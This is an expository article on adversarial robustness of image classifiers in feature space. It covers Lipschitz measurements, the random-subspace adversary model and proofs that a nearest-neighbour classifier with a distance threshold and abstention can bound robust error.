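# Abstention as a defence against attacks in feature space: nearest-neighbour classifiers that can answer "don't know"

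## Background: feature space, nearest neighbours and an adversary with random directions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning system misclassify it. The input is usually a photograph. A neural network labels the original correctly, but after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, the network gives a different label, sometimes an absurd one.

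Most neural-network classifiers have two parts. The first and far larger part, the feature map F, turns an input into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A small final stage, often a single linear layer, then assigns a class to that vector. The space of feature vectors is called feature space. If an input has n₁ numbers and a feature vector has n₂, then F is a function from ℝ^n₁ to ℝ^n₂. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, n₁ is 150,528 (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) and n₂ is 2,048. Good training puts images of the same class close together in feature space and images of other classes further away, so a simple final stage is enough.

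The nearest-neighbour rule is one of the simplest final stages. It stores the feature vectors of m labelled training points. For a new input x, it computes F(x), finds the stored vector at the smallest Euclidean distance, and returns the label of that training point. Some stored vector is always the closest, however far it is from F(x), so the rule always returns a class. A linear layer also always returns a class, because its regions extend to infinity.

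A classifier that can abstain may output "don't know" instead of a class. A nearest-neighbour classifier can do this by answering only if the nearest training point lies within a threshold distance τ. Refusals should also carry a penalty, because somebody must then examine the case or leave it undecided. The standard reference for quantifying this penalty is C. K. Chow's 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a refusal. If the most probable class has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the best policy is to refuse exactly when 1 − p exceeds c. At c = 0.1, the classifier refuses whenever p is below 0.9.

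Chow's rule needs correct probabilities, but an attacker tries to make them incorrect. An altered image can receive a very high p for the wrong class. A defence can keep Chow's penalty c for abstaining, but it needs other evidence that an input is strange. The input's distance from the training data could provide that evidence.

### Why a small change to an input can move its features far

A linear unit multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes each value by 8/255, a common limit in experiments, the image moves a Euclidean distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, all 3,072 changes push the output in the same direction. With weights of average size 1, the output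 moves by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.

Random changes of the same size move the output far less, because they mostly cancel. If every weight is +1 or −1 and the signs of the pixel changes are random, the output typically moves by about 1.74. An attacker who chooses the signs can therefore move it √3072, or about 55, times as far, and this factor grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation, which applies even to a simple linear network, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015).

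Depth can also increase stretching, because the stretch factors of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that can each double a distance can multiply it by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Many modern networks use residual layers, which add a correction φ(x) to their input x instead of replacing it. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), such a layer stretches distances by at most 1 plus the largest stretch of φ, so ten residual layers whose corrections preserve distance have the same upper limit of 1,024. The actual stretch may be smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not line up with the direction that the next layer stretches most.

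Some networks can also stretch distances more than their weights suggest. Batch normalisation is a standard layer that rescales each feature according to its size across a batch of examples, and engineers use it because it makes training more stable. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with such layers can stretch distances by a factor that grows exponentially with depth, even when every weight matrix is orthogonal and so stretches nothing. Checking each weight matrix separately can therefore miss the instability. The proof takes two batches that are exponentially close together. Written as matrices, the first lacks full rank and the second barely has it. Repeated rescaling magnifies this tiny difference to an ordinary size, while the first batch stays short of full rank. This is a worst case,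 because the proof chooses the weights to produce the effect, and the "input" is a whole batch, not one image.

### Lipschitz constants, and what people have measured

The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For F it is the smallest number L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

That is the global constant. A local constant at x applies the same condition only to points x′ within some radius of x, so it describes what an attacker whose changes are limited in size can do to that input. The linear unit above, with weights of ±1, has a global constant of √3072 ≈ 55.4 when the change to the image is measured by Euclidean distance, and 3,072 when it is measured by the largest change to any single pixel. Published figures use several norms, and figures in different norms are not comparable.

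Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so researchers bound it from below and above. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, explain the two usual bounds. The lower bound uses the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Its largest singular value at an input is the most the network stretches very small changes to that input, and the largest such value over a sample of inputs cannot exceed the true constant. The upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For a linear layer, that constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

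For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the lower and upper bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound is already around 10²⁷ before training. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to the true value on realistic inputs. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the lower bound was 135.8 and the product bound 389.1, while a search over a million points covering the whole input region gave 144.2. For ResNet-18, they also blended the thousand images with the largest Jacobians to make harder inputs, which raised the stretch by less than a factor of two.

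Newer work on upper bounds supports this. For random networks ten neurons wide, the tables in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) show a product bound of 21 at five layers and 564,727 at twenty-five, while a tighter but slower method gives 4.9 and 26.2. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Both reached 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8, so accuracy alone does not determine the Lipschitz constant. They also trained a language model of 145 million parameters whose bound, 10²⁶⁴, is too large to give any information about how the model behaves. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in an ordinary model of the same accuracy.

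Averages, by contrast, underestimate the Lipschitz constant. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports the mean stretch of an embedding network over pairs of inputs that differ by random noise, and warns that this mean is only a lower bound on the constant. An attacker looks for the pair that the network stretches most, which random noise seldom finds.

The best-known local measurements come from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). They searched around each test image for the permitted change with the highest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged the ratios over the images. Output change was the sum of the absolute changes in all the class scores, and input change was the largest change to any pixel. The average ratio was 425.71 for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and 13.05 for the smoothest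 network in the comparison, whose training penalised changes of output near each training image. On a subset of ImageNet, the two figures were 32,228.51 and 200.90. With the CIFAR-10 pixel limit of 0.031, a ratio of 425.71 allows the ten class scores to shift by about 13 in total, and 13.05 allows about 0.4. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 93.81% of the clean test images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

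The newest measurements, from November 2026, concern the features themselves. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, examined seven trained image encoders, including ResNet-50 and the vision–language model CLIP. For small image changes of equal size, the Jacobian predicts that the features move about 130 to 220 times as far when the change is along the most sensitive pixel direction as when it is along a random one. But the prediction already fails at a change of roughly one grey level (one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, averaged over the pixels). At that size, a change along the most sensitive direction moved the features only 2% to 18% of the predicted distance (0.06% to 3.2% of the predicted squared distance).

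A large Jacobian therefore overstates how far one push in a straight line moves the features. But attackers can recompute the direction after every step. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested DeepFool, an attack that works this way, on four image classifiers. Its first step had a median size of 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels, less than the rounding error of an image file, yet it changed the label in 8.5% to 39.4% of the images. Even where the linear prediction was least accurate, the median attack needed only three or four steps. The random directions in these measurements are directions in pixel space, so the figures don't show which way the features move.

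A Lipschitz constant is also a limited measure of danger because it depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 1,000 multiplies both the constant and the distances between classes by 1,000, so a nearest-neighbour rule returns the same labels. The danger depends on how far an attacker can move a feature vector relative to the separation r, the distance in feature space from a test point to the nearest training point of another class.

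### The random-subspace adversary

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, take large movements in feature space as given and ask what a classifier can still do about them. (The journal version appeared in 2023.) An adversary who could move F(x) any distance in any direction would always win, by placing it on top of a training point of some other class. Their model therefore leaves the distance unlimited and restricts the directions. The order of events matters a good deal:

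1. The defender settles on the feature map, the training points and the complete decision rule, including any threshold.
2. A natural test input x arrives, with true label y.
3. Chance selects a subspace S of feature space, uniformly at random among those of dimension n₃.
4. The adversary, who knows the decision rule, F, x, y and S, replaces F(x) with any point of F(x) + S.

The adversary can move the feature vector anywhere on a random line through F(x) if n₃ is 1, or anywhere on a random plane through F(x) if n₃ is 2. Balcan and colleagues picture F as squashing the small ball of permitted changes around x into an infinitely thin and infinitely wide pancake. The true label stays y however far the feature vector moves, because the movement is assumed to come from a change to the input that no person would notice.

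The robust error at x is the chance that the adversary obtains a wrong label. For a decision rule f it is

Pr over S [ some point e in F(x) + S has f(e) ≠ y and f(e) ≠ "don't know" ].

A refusal does not count as an error, so an adversary who only provokes refusals gains nothing by this measure. In some applications, though, such refusals would be a real nuisance.

The words "some point" in the formula make defence difficult, mainly because the defence has to hold at every point of the random subspace at once, and a good average over the subspace is not enough. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain why certain algorithms run fast in practice despite terrible worst cases, also combines an adversary with chance, but there the adversary chooses a point first and random noise then moves it. If an adversary needs to land inside a small ball in a space of many dimensions,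 this noise moves even a perfectly aimed point out of the ball. In the random-subspace model, the adversary sees the subspace before choosing a point, so it can land in the ball whenever the subspace touches it.

One random direction is enough to defeat any classifier that must always answer, while the positive results for abstaining classifiers require n₃ to be much smaller than n₂. These results allow n₃ to equal or exceed n₁, which would cover an attacker who uses every input dimension. But image networks usually have more input dimensions than features. ResNet-50, for example, has 150,528 input values and only 2,048 features, so the dimension counts alone don't show that n₃ is much smaller than n₂. One has to assume that F stretches the input ball a long way in only a few feature directions, and that those directions are random with respect to the training data. Much of the dispute about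 the defence concerns that assumption.

Balcan and colleagues also apply the model to strategic classification, where the people or firms being classified adjust their observable features to get the result they want. Their example is a public rating of employers that relies on the ratio of managers to associates. A company can set that ratio to almost anything by handing out new job titles, without changing pay or duties. Earlier work on such cases mostly assumes that the classifier's designer knows, or can learn by experiment, how a company's actions move it in feature space. The random subspace models the situation of a designer who doesn't know this and must deploy the classifier before seeing any manipulation.

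### A map that moves only the attacked points

It may seem doubtful that a feature map could be perfectly well behaved on natural data and wild right next to it. Balcan and colleagues give a construction that does this. Let every natural data point have whole-number coordinates, and let the adversary move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most 1/4. Write int(x) for the whole-number point nearest to x, and frac(x) for the remainder x − int(x). For each whole-number point, draw a long random vector w, independently of the others. The feature map is

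F(x) = x + ⟨w, frac(x)⟩ w,

where ⟨w, frac(x)⟩ is the inner product and w is the vector belonging to int(x).

On natural data the remainder is zero, so F(x) = x. Suppose the natural point (3, 5) has the random vector w = (60, 80), of length 100. The adversary shifts the input by (−0.15, −0.20), a distance of 0.25. The inner product of this shift with w is −9 − 16 = −25, so F adds −25 times w, and the features land at (−1497.15, −1995.20). The shift of 0.25 in the input therefore moves the features by about 2,500. If the adversary had moved the input the same distance at right angles to w, say by (−0.20, 0.15), the inner product would have been zero and the features would have moved by only 0.25.

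Near a natural point, the map stretches distances along w by a factor of 1 + ‖w‖², here 10,001, and leaves distances perpendicular to w unchanged. By choosing how far to move along w in either direction, the adversary can reach any position on a segment about 5,000 long centred on the original point. As ‖w‖ grows, the segment becomes a full line in a random direction, which is the set of positions available to the random-subspace adversary with n₃ = 1.

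Suppose also that a point's true label is positive if x₁ ≥ 1/2 and negative otherwise. Every whole-number point lies at least 1/2 from this boundary, so moving it by 1/4 can never change its true label. A classifier that applies the same boundary in feature space makes no mistakes on natural data, but it labels the attacked version of (3, 5) negative, since −1497.15 is far below 1/2. If the training data lie within, say, a hundred units of the origin, the attacked point is far from every training point, and a rule with a distance threshold would abstain.

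Nobody trained this map, and it shows only that the behaviour is possible. Balcan and colleagues call the whole model an abstraction. In a real network, an attacker can move the features only so far, and the available directions do not form an exact subspace. They have in mind a network that has already been trained, perhaps with the best available methods for robustness, but whose designers find that attackers can still push many test points across a decision boundary, even though the natural classes are well separated in feature space. They propose changing only the network's last stage, so that it abstains when a feature vector lies too far from the training data. They do not offer the model as a target for designing new architectures or training methods.

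## Why a classifier that must always answer loses

Suppose a trained network separates natural data perfectly, with each class in its own tight cluster and wide gaps between the clusters. Balcan and colleagues prove that if the classifier must name a class at every point of feature space, an adversary who can move an input any distance along one random direction in that space still succeeds about half the time against at least one class.

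Let f be any rule that divides feature space into two or more classes. Let the data have any distribution, and pick any small number δ > 0. Then there is a class y* such that, for a share of at least 1 − δ of the points x in that class,

Pr over v [ f(F(x) + tv) ≠ y* for some t > 0 ] ≥ 1/2 − δ,

where v is a random direction, a vector of length 1. With δ = 0.05, at least 45% of directions defeat each of 95% of the points in class y*. The defender has to settle on f before chance draws v, because a classifier that knew v could ignore every point's position along it.

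### The proof

The idea is to look at feature space from so far away that all the data seem to sit at one point.

1. Choose a radius ρ so large that, in every class, a share of at least 1 − δ of the feature vectors lies within ρ of the origin. Every distribution has such a radius.
2. Choose a much larger radius R, so large that a ball of radius R still overlaps at least 1 − δ of its old volume after moving a distance ρ.
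3. Centre the large ball on the origin and measure how much of it each class fills. Two classes cannot both fill more than half, so some class fills at most half. Call it y*. A random point of the ball then has a label other than y* with probability at least 1/2.
4. Take a point x of class y* with F(x) within ρ of the origin, and centre the ball on F(x) instead. At most a share δ of the volume is new, so a random point z of the moved ball has a label other than y* with probability at least 1/2 − δ.
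5. The direction from F(x) to z is uniformly random, because a ball looks the same in all directions from its centre. Picking z therefore amounts to picking a random direction v and then a distance. If z has a wrong label, an adversary who receives v can move to z and win.

Step 5 favours the defender because it uses only one random point on the ray, while the adversary can search the whole ray for a wrong label.

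The same argument proves more than the theorem states. At most one class can fill more than half of the ball, so every other class is vulnerable. If a class fills a share q of the ball, the adversary beats it with probability at least 1 − q − δ. With ten classes filling equal shares, the adversary beats each one with probability at least 0.9 − δ.

### Bending the boundary, and using both ends of the line

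With two classes, a defender who gives one class more room to protect it only shifts losses to the other. If one class fills 90% of the ball, its guaranteed loss falls to 10% − δ, but the other's rises to 90% − δ.

In an extreme case, the defender draws a ball of radius 1 around the negative points and labels everything else positive. In a feature space of 512 dimensions, a random ray from a positive point four units from the ball's centre hits the ball with a probability below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so that point is practically safe. But every ray from a negative point eventually leaves the ball, so the adversary always succeeds against negative points. The defender can enclose both classes tightly only by leaving the remaining space unlabelled, as a distance threshold does.

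The theorem covers movement in only one direction along v, whereas the random-subspace adversary can move both ways. If the boundary is flat, a ray points towards it half the time, but a full line always crosses it unless the two are parallel, which has probability zero. The adversary therefore wins every time, against both classes. With a generous limit on movement, the success rate is slightly below 100%, because a nearly parallel line may cross the boundary beyond the limit.

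Some curved boundaries do much better against an adversary who can use the full line. In 512 dimensions, let the label be A if the squares of the first 256 coordinates add up to more than the squares of the other 256, and B otherwise. Suppose natural points of class A are zero in the last 256 coordinates, and natural points of class B are zero in the first 256. Squaring removes the sign, so the two far ends of a line have the same label, and for a random line that label is equally likely to be A or B. The adversary wins about 51% of the time against either class. The extra 1% comes from lines that pass briefly through the other class's region near the data. So no general theorem can guarantee a success rate much above one half, even for an adversary who uses both ends.

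### How far the adversary has to move

In a real network, an attack can move features only so far, and how much this limit matters depends on R, the radius of the ball used in the proof. The proof requires only that the ball be large enough, and R = ρ√n₂/δ is always enough. For n₂ = 512 and δ = 0.05, that is about 450 times the radius of the data.

The square root appears because, in many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies within a few multiples of R/√n₂ of any flat slice through its centre. A shift that is small compared with R can therefore still remove a good part of the overlap, unless it is also small compared with R/√n₂. The share of volume lost is roughly 0.4 · ρ√n₂/R when this number is small. A radius of 450ρ loses about 2%, and a radius of about 180ρ would keep the loss to 5%.

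Even 180 data radii is a long way to move, so the table gives the adversary's chances at n₂ = 512 for several limits on movement. The second column shows what the volume argument still guarantees for any classifier, for movement in one direction. The other two columns are for a simple case in which the classes form two tight clusters on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at distance ρ from it.

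| Limit on movement | Guaranteed by the proof | Flat boundary, one end | Flat boundary, both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10ρ | nothing | 1% | 2% |
| 20ρ | 7% | 13% | 26% |
| 50ρ | 32% | 33% | 65% |
| 100ρ | 41% | 41% | 82% |
| 180ρ | 45% | 45% | 90% |

The proof gives no guarantee when the adversary can move features by less than about 17ρ. At 10ρ, a plain linear classifier that cannot abstain withstands the adversary about 98% of the time. Limiting movement can therefore protect a classifier that always answers, and the theorem is much weaker evidence against such classifiers if real attacks move features by only a few data radii.

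This fits an earlier result by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), who proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that reaching a flat boundary along a random line in d dimensions takes about √d times the shortest distance to it. If the attacker can choose the best direction within a random subspace of dimension s, the factor falls to about √(d/s). In pixel-space tests on four combinations of network and dataset, the smallest successful change was on average 4% to 10% larger than predicted when s was a hundredth of d. Trained networks have curved boundaries in pixel space, and the formula for curved boundaries requires small curvature. In feature space, however, a linear final layer makes the boundary between any two classes exactly flat.

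Limiting how far the adversary can move therefore helps less against a subspace of several dimensions. With n₂ = 512 and a limit of 10ρ, an adversary crosses the flat boundary about 2% of the time on a random line and about 40% of the time in a random five-dimensional subspace.

### An adversary who can change one coordinate

The theorem also requires the random direction to mix the coordinates, as Balcan and colleagues show with a three-dimensional example. All positive points lie at (1, 1, 1), all negative points lie at (−1, −1, −1), and the adversary may change one coordinate to any value. A classifier that answers "positive" if at least two coordinates are above zero, and "negative" otherwise, defeats this adversary without ever abstaining, because the two unchanged coordinates still form a correct majority.

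The example needs three dimensions. In two dimensions, the adversary can reach (1, −1) from the positive point (1, 1) by changing the second coordinate, and from the negative point (−1, −1) by changing the first. Whichever label the classifier gives (1, −1), it will be wrong for one of these two attacks.

The same majority vote fails against a random direction v, as the theorem predicts. Far along the ray from (1, 1, 1) in direction v, each coordinate has the same sign as the corresponding coordinate of v. The adversary wins when two or more of these signs are negative, which happens with probability exactly 1/2. An adversary who can choose between v and −v always wins, because one of them has a majority of negative signs.

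In the earlier example of rating employers, it therefore matters which ratios a manipulation changes, as well as by how much. If a company can inflate only one of several published ratios, a vote among them may be a sufficient defence. If a single decision shifts all the ratios, in proportions the designer doesn't know, the situation is closer to the one in the theorem.

### Unlimited changes to a few inputs

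*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) inspired Balcan and colleagues, but it reaches an apparently opposite conclusion about changes to single coordinates. The adversary in that paper may change only a few input values, but by any amount, and must obtain a particular wrong label.

Shamir and colleagues begin with a space divided by flat boundaries. Twenty boundaries can create about a million cells, each with its own pattern of twenty signs showing which side of each boundary it is on. If an attacker changes some coordinates by a large enough amount, the starting position stops mattering, and the direction of the change relative to each boundary determines the sign pattern. By varying the ratio between changes to two coordinates, an attacker can produce 40 sign patterns. With 250 inputs there are 31,125 pairs of coordinates,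 which would produce more patterns than there are cells if none repeated. Many do repeat, and in the experiments the pairs covered about 35% of all patterns at 250 inputs, but coverage rose quickly towards 100% with more inputs.

For this to work, each coordinate must affect many boundaries, as it does when the boundaries have random orientations. The boundaries of the majority vote run along the axes, so each coordinate affects only one of them. Shamir and colleagues mention a similar exception, in which one cell contains the points whose coordinates are all below 1 and another contains the points whose coordinates are all above 2. Moving between these cells requires changing every coordinate, but defining them takes two boundaries per dimension.

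For a neural network with k classes, Shamir and colleagues argue that changing about k input values is typically enough. The attacker picks a natural example of the target class and draws a straight line to it from the original input. The network's k class scores change along this line, and the attacker reproduces those changes by altering only k chosen inputs, solving k linear equations at each stage. The equations change along the way because the network is piecewise linear, but the attacker keeps altering the same inputs. One additional input helps where the procedure would otherwise get stuck. On a small network for handwritten digits, changes to the same 11 of 784 pixels could turn a "7" into any other digit. The procedure found no such attack with 10 pixels.

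Neither result implies the other. Balcan and colleagues' result applies to every partition of the space and needs only one random direction, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong label results. Shamir and colleagues let the attacker choose the label, but they assume boundaries without special alignments and allow pixel values outside the range of a real image.

Their attack reproduces all the class scores of a natural example, so it would also get past a classifier that abstains when its scores show low confidence. If the argument carries over from class scores to features, changing roughly 2,048 of ResNet-50's 150,528 input values could reproduce another image's feature vector exactly, and a distance threshold would not detect that either. In the random-subspace model, such an attack is almost impossible because the adversary does not choose the subspace.

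### Small changes and the role of dimension

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, also start from a class that fills at most half of the space, but they give the adversary small changes in the best direction instead of unlimited changes in a random one. Their space is the cube of all images with n pixel values between 0 and 1. In many dimensions, almost every point of the cube lies close to any region that fills half of it. A random image of the class is therefore either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of a wrong label, with probability at least

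1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this corrected form of the bound. U is the highest density of the class, which equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube. In that case, ε = 1 gives a probability of 99.3%, even though the cube's diagonal is about 388 units long for a ResNet-50 input.

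Real image classes are much more concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class in three image collections, after adding altered copies of the images to get at least 30,000 per class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 64 by 64 pixels, the average volume was about e^(−1.82n), so U is at least about e^(1.82n). The bound then gives a positive probability only if the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds roughly 0.58, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. Typical attacks in their experiments needed a mean squared change of only 0.0001 or less. Balcan and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their attacker can move a point any distance, so the spread of the data doesn't matter.

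Adding dimensions has opposite effects in the two theorems. In the model of Shafahi and colleagues, it helps the adversary if the density stays bounded, because the permitted change can grow with the diagonal of the cube. In the random-direction model, it leaves the theorem's figure of one half unchanged but increases the distance the adversary must travel, in proportion to √n₂.

Shafahi and colleagues doubt that dimension by itself makes images vulnerable. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness per pixel unchanged. But ordinarily trained networks were easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attributed to weak training. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the same tendency in real images shrunk from high-resolution originals. On the seed photographs, they found that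 the change needed to fool a ResNet-50 with a denoising defence on 90% of the images fell from about 2.2 grey levels per pixel at 64 by 64 to about 1.1 at 400 by 400. They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that their bound does not apply to a classifier that can answer "don't know", because the regions with a class label may then fill only a tiny part of the cube. They add that an adversary could still easily push images into the region where the classifier answers "don't know".

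## How a distance threshold restores robustness, and what it costs

An attacker can defeat a classifier that always answers by moving a point along one random direction, because the classifier labels every point of feature space, including those far from any data. A defender can instead abstain on those distant points. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, the first version of a paper by Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), does this with a nearest-neighbour rule that answers only close to its training points.

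### The algorithm

The rule has two settings, the threshold τ and the outlier-removal distance σ:

1. Compute the feature vectors of the m labelled training points.
2. Delete every training point that lies closer than σ to a training point of another class. Both members of such a pair go.
3. For a new input x, find the remaining training point nearest to F(x).
4. If its distance from F(x) is less than τ, return its label.
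5. Otherwise, answer "don't know".

Setting σ to 0 skips the deletion, and an infinite τ gives the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule. With a finite τ, the classifier answers only inside balls of radius τ around the m training points. The adversary's line is infinitely long, but at most 2τm of it lies inside these balls, and the adversary can use only the balls of a wrong class. Each answer also comes with evidence that a person can check, namely a training example and its distance from the input. Balcan and colleagues describe this as a step towards "proof-carrying predictions".

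The distance threshold works because it makes the classifier abstain on inputs far from the training data, including those where a linear classifier would be most confident. The common policy of abstaining only near the boundary between two classes does not stop this adversary, who can move an input across the boundary and keep going until the classifier is confident of the wrong class. Balcan and colleagues point out that a linear classifier with this policy can therefore always be fooled if the adversary can move the input far enough.

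### The bound for one random line

A test point has feature vector F(x), and a training point z of another class lies at distance D from F(x). The adversary can obtain z's label only at a point within τ of z, and can reach such a point only if the random line passes through the ball of radius τ around z. The lines through F(x) that do this form a double cone whose axis passes through z and whose half-angle θ satisfies sin θ = τ/D.

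To find what share of all lines lies in the cone, draw a sphere of radius D around F(x). The cone cuts two opposite caps out of the sphere, and each cap has a flat base of radius D sin θ = τ. Such a cap fits inside a hemisphere of radius τ standing on the same base. Both shapes are convex, so the inner one has the smaller surface, and the two caps together have at most the area of a full sphere of radius τ. In n₂ dimensions, the area of a sphere grows as the radius to the power n₂ − 1. Therefore

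Pr [ the line passes within τ of z ] ≤ (τ/D)^(n₂ − 1).

There are at most m training points of other classes, and none is closer than r. Adding up their probabilities gives

robust error at x ≤ m (τ/r)^(n₂ − 1).

The bound requires no assumption about how the data are distributed. It holds separately for each test point, with that point's own r, and the only randomness is in the adversary's direction.

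Take n₂ = 512 and m = 50,000, the feature dimension of the network ResNet-18 and the size of the CIFAR-10 training set:

| τ/r | Half-angle of the cone | Bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 64° | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.97 | 76° | about 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 82° | 294, so no information |

These cones are wide. In three dimensions, a double cone with a half-angle of 64° contains 56% of all lines. In 512 dimensions, a double cone with the same half-angle contains almost none, because a random line is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. About two thirds of random lines make an angle of more than 87.5° with the cone's axis. The defender can therefore set the threshold to a large fraction of r, which would be very risky in two or three dimensions.

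The bound drops below 1 when τ/r is under 0.979 and below 1% when τ/r is about 0.970. The number of training points has little effect on these limits. With a million points instead of 50,000, the ratio for a 1% bound is 0.965. The bound is also somewhat pessimistic because it treats every training point as a wrong-class point at the minimum distance r and ignores the protection from right-class points closer to the line. Even for a single wrong-class point, the exact area of the caps is about a seventh of the bound at τ/r = 0.97.

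### A random subspace of several dimensions

An adversary with n₃ directions can cancel the part of the gap between F(x) and z that lies in the subspace S. The adversary can then reach the ball around z only if the remaining part, perpendicular to S, is no longer than τ. On average, a random subspace removes a share n₃/n₂ of the squared distance, so the remaining distance is typically D√(1 − n₃/n₂), or about 0.90 D when n₂ = 512 and n₃ = 100.

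For a threshold that is small compared with r√(1 − n₃/n₂), Balcan and colleagues prove that the robust error at x is at most

m · ( Aτ / (r√(1 − n₃/n₂)) )^(n₂ − n₃) + m · b^(n₂ − n₃),

where A > 0 and 0 < b < 1 are fixed constants. The proof builds the subspace one direction at a time:

1. Draw a random direction v₁, then a random direction v₂ perpendicular to v₁, then v₃ perpendicular to both, and so on up to n₃ directions. Together they span a uniformly random subspace.
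2. After i directions, project feature space onto the n₂ − i dimensions perpendicular to all of them. The adversary can move freely along the directions already drawn, so the only distance that still matters is the distance Dᵢ between F(x) and z in this projection.
3. By a standard result, the random projection theorem, projecting a fixed vector from n₂ dimensions onto k random ones leaves close to a share k/n₂ of its squared length. The chance of a large deviation falls exponentially with k. So Dᵢ is at least a constant times r√((n₂ − i)/n₂), apart from rare exceptions.
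4. The next direction is a random line in the projected space, so the cone argument applies there, with n₂ − i dimensions in place of n₂.
5. Add up the probabilities of failure over the n₃ steps and the m training points. The last step has the fewest dimensions left, and it fixes the exponent n₂ − n₃.

The second term of the bound comes from the rare exceptions in step 3, where z is unusually close to F(x) after projection. Lowering τ does not reduce this term. The theorem does not specify A and b, so it gives no numerical bound for a particular network.

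A second theorem mends both defects by measuring the dangerous region directly. By symmetry, one can hold the subspace fixed and let the direction from F(x) to z be random instead. The adversary succeeds against z only if a random point on the unit sphere lies within τ/D of the fixed subspace, and the area of that band has an explicit formula. When τ is small compared with r, the robust error is at most a constant times

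m / (n₂ − n₃) · (τ/r)^(n₂ − n₃) · 1 / B(n₃/2, (n₂ − n₃)/2),

where B is the Beta function, B(p, q) = ∫₀¹ t^(p−1) (1 − t)^(q−1) dt. The power of τ/r no longer contains an unknown constant, and the term in b has gone. The Beta function measures how much an adversary gains from extra dimensions. At n₂ = 512 and n₃ = 100, the factor that multiplies m(τ/r)⁴¹² is of the order of 10⁵³, which the power of τ/r then has to overcome.

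The same geometry gives exact probabilities for a single training point, because the squared length of the perpendicular part, as a share of D², follows a Beta distribution. Multiplying that probability by m = 50,000 shows how large τ may be if the bound on robust error is to stay at 1%:

| Adversary's dimensions n₃ (of 512) | Typical share of the distance left, √(1 − n₃/n₂) | Largest τ/r for a 1% bound |
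|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| 25 | 0.975 | 0.924 |
| 50 | 0.950 | 0.886 |
| 100 | 0.897 | 0.814 |
| 200 | 0.781 | 0.672 |

The defence weakens gradually as the adversary controls more dimensions. If the adversary controls 200 of the 512 dimensions, a threshold of two thirds of r is still safe.

### Directions that are not uniformly random

Real attacks are unlikely to move features in uniformly random directions. Balcan and colleagues extend the guarantee to subspaces drawn from any distribution whose density is at most κ. If E is the bound for uniform subspaces, the new bound is a constant times κE. This holds because the subspaces that pass within τ of a wrong-class point form a small region in the space of all subspaces, and a distribution with limited density can put only limited probability there.

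Suppose κ is measured relative to the uniform density, so that a uniform draw has κ = 1. With one random line and τ/r = 0.9, even κ = 10¹² leaves a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. At τ/r = 0.97, κ = 100 raises the bound to 0.87. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?*, describe the extension as letting the adversary choose any smooth distribution over the directions. It doesn't cover an attacker who can aim exactly at a training point, because a distribution that puts all its probability on one direction has no finite κ.

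### Removing training points near other classes

All these bounds depend on r, and a single stray training point can make r tiny. This often doesn't happen in well-trained networks because of neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather close to a single point. With noisy data or a less perfect feature map, some training points end up next to points of another class, and step 2 of the algorithm deletes them.

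After the deletion, any two remaining training points of different classes are at least σ apart. That alone doesn't protect a new test point, which may still lie close to a wrong-class training point. Balcan and colleagues therefore assume that balls of radius τ/2, N of them in total, cover the data that remain in each class, and that points in balls of different classes are at least σ apart. They also assume that a test point falls in a ball of its own class except with some small probability η. If τ is small compared with σ, the robust error is then at most a constant times

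N · ( Aτ / ((σ + τ/2)√(1 − n₃/n₂)) )^(n₂ − n₃) + N · b^(n₂ − n₃) + η.

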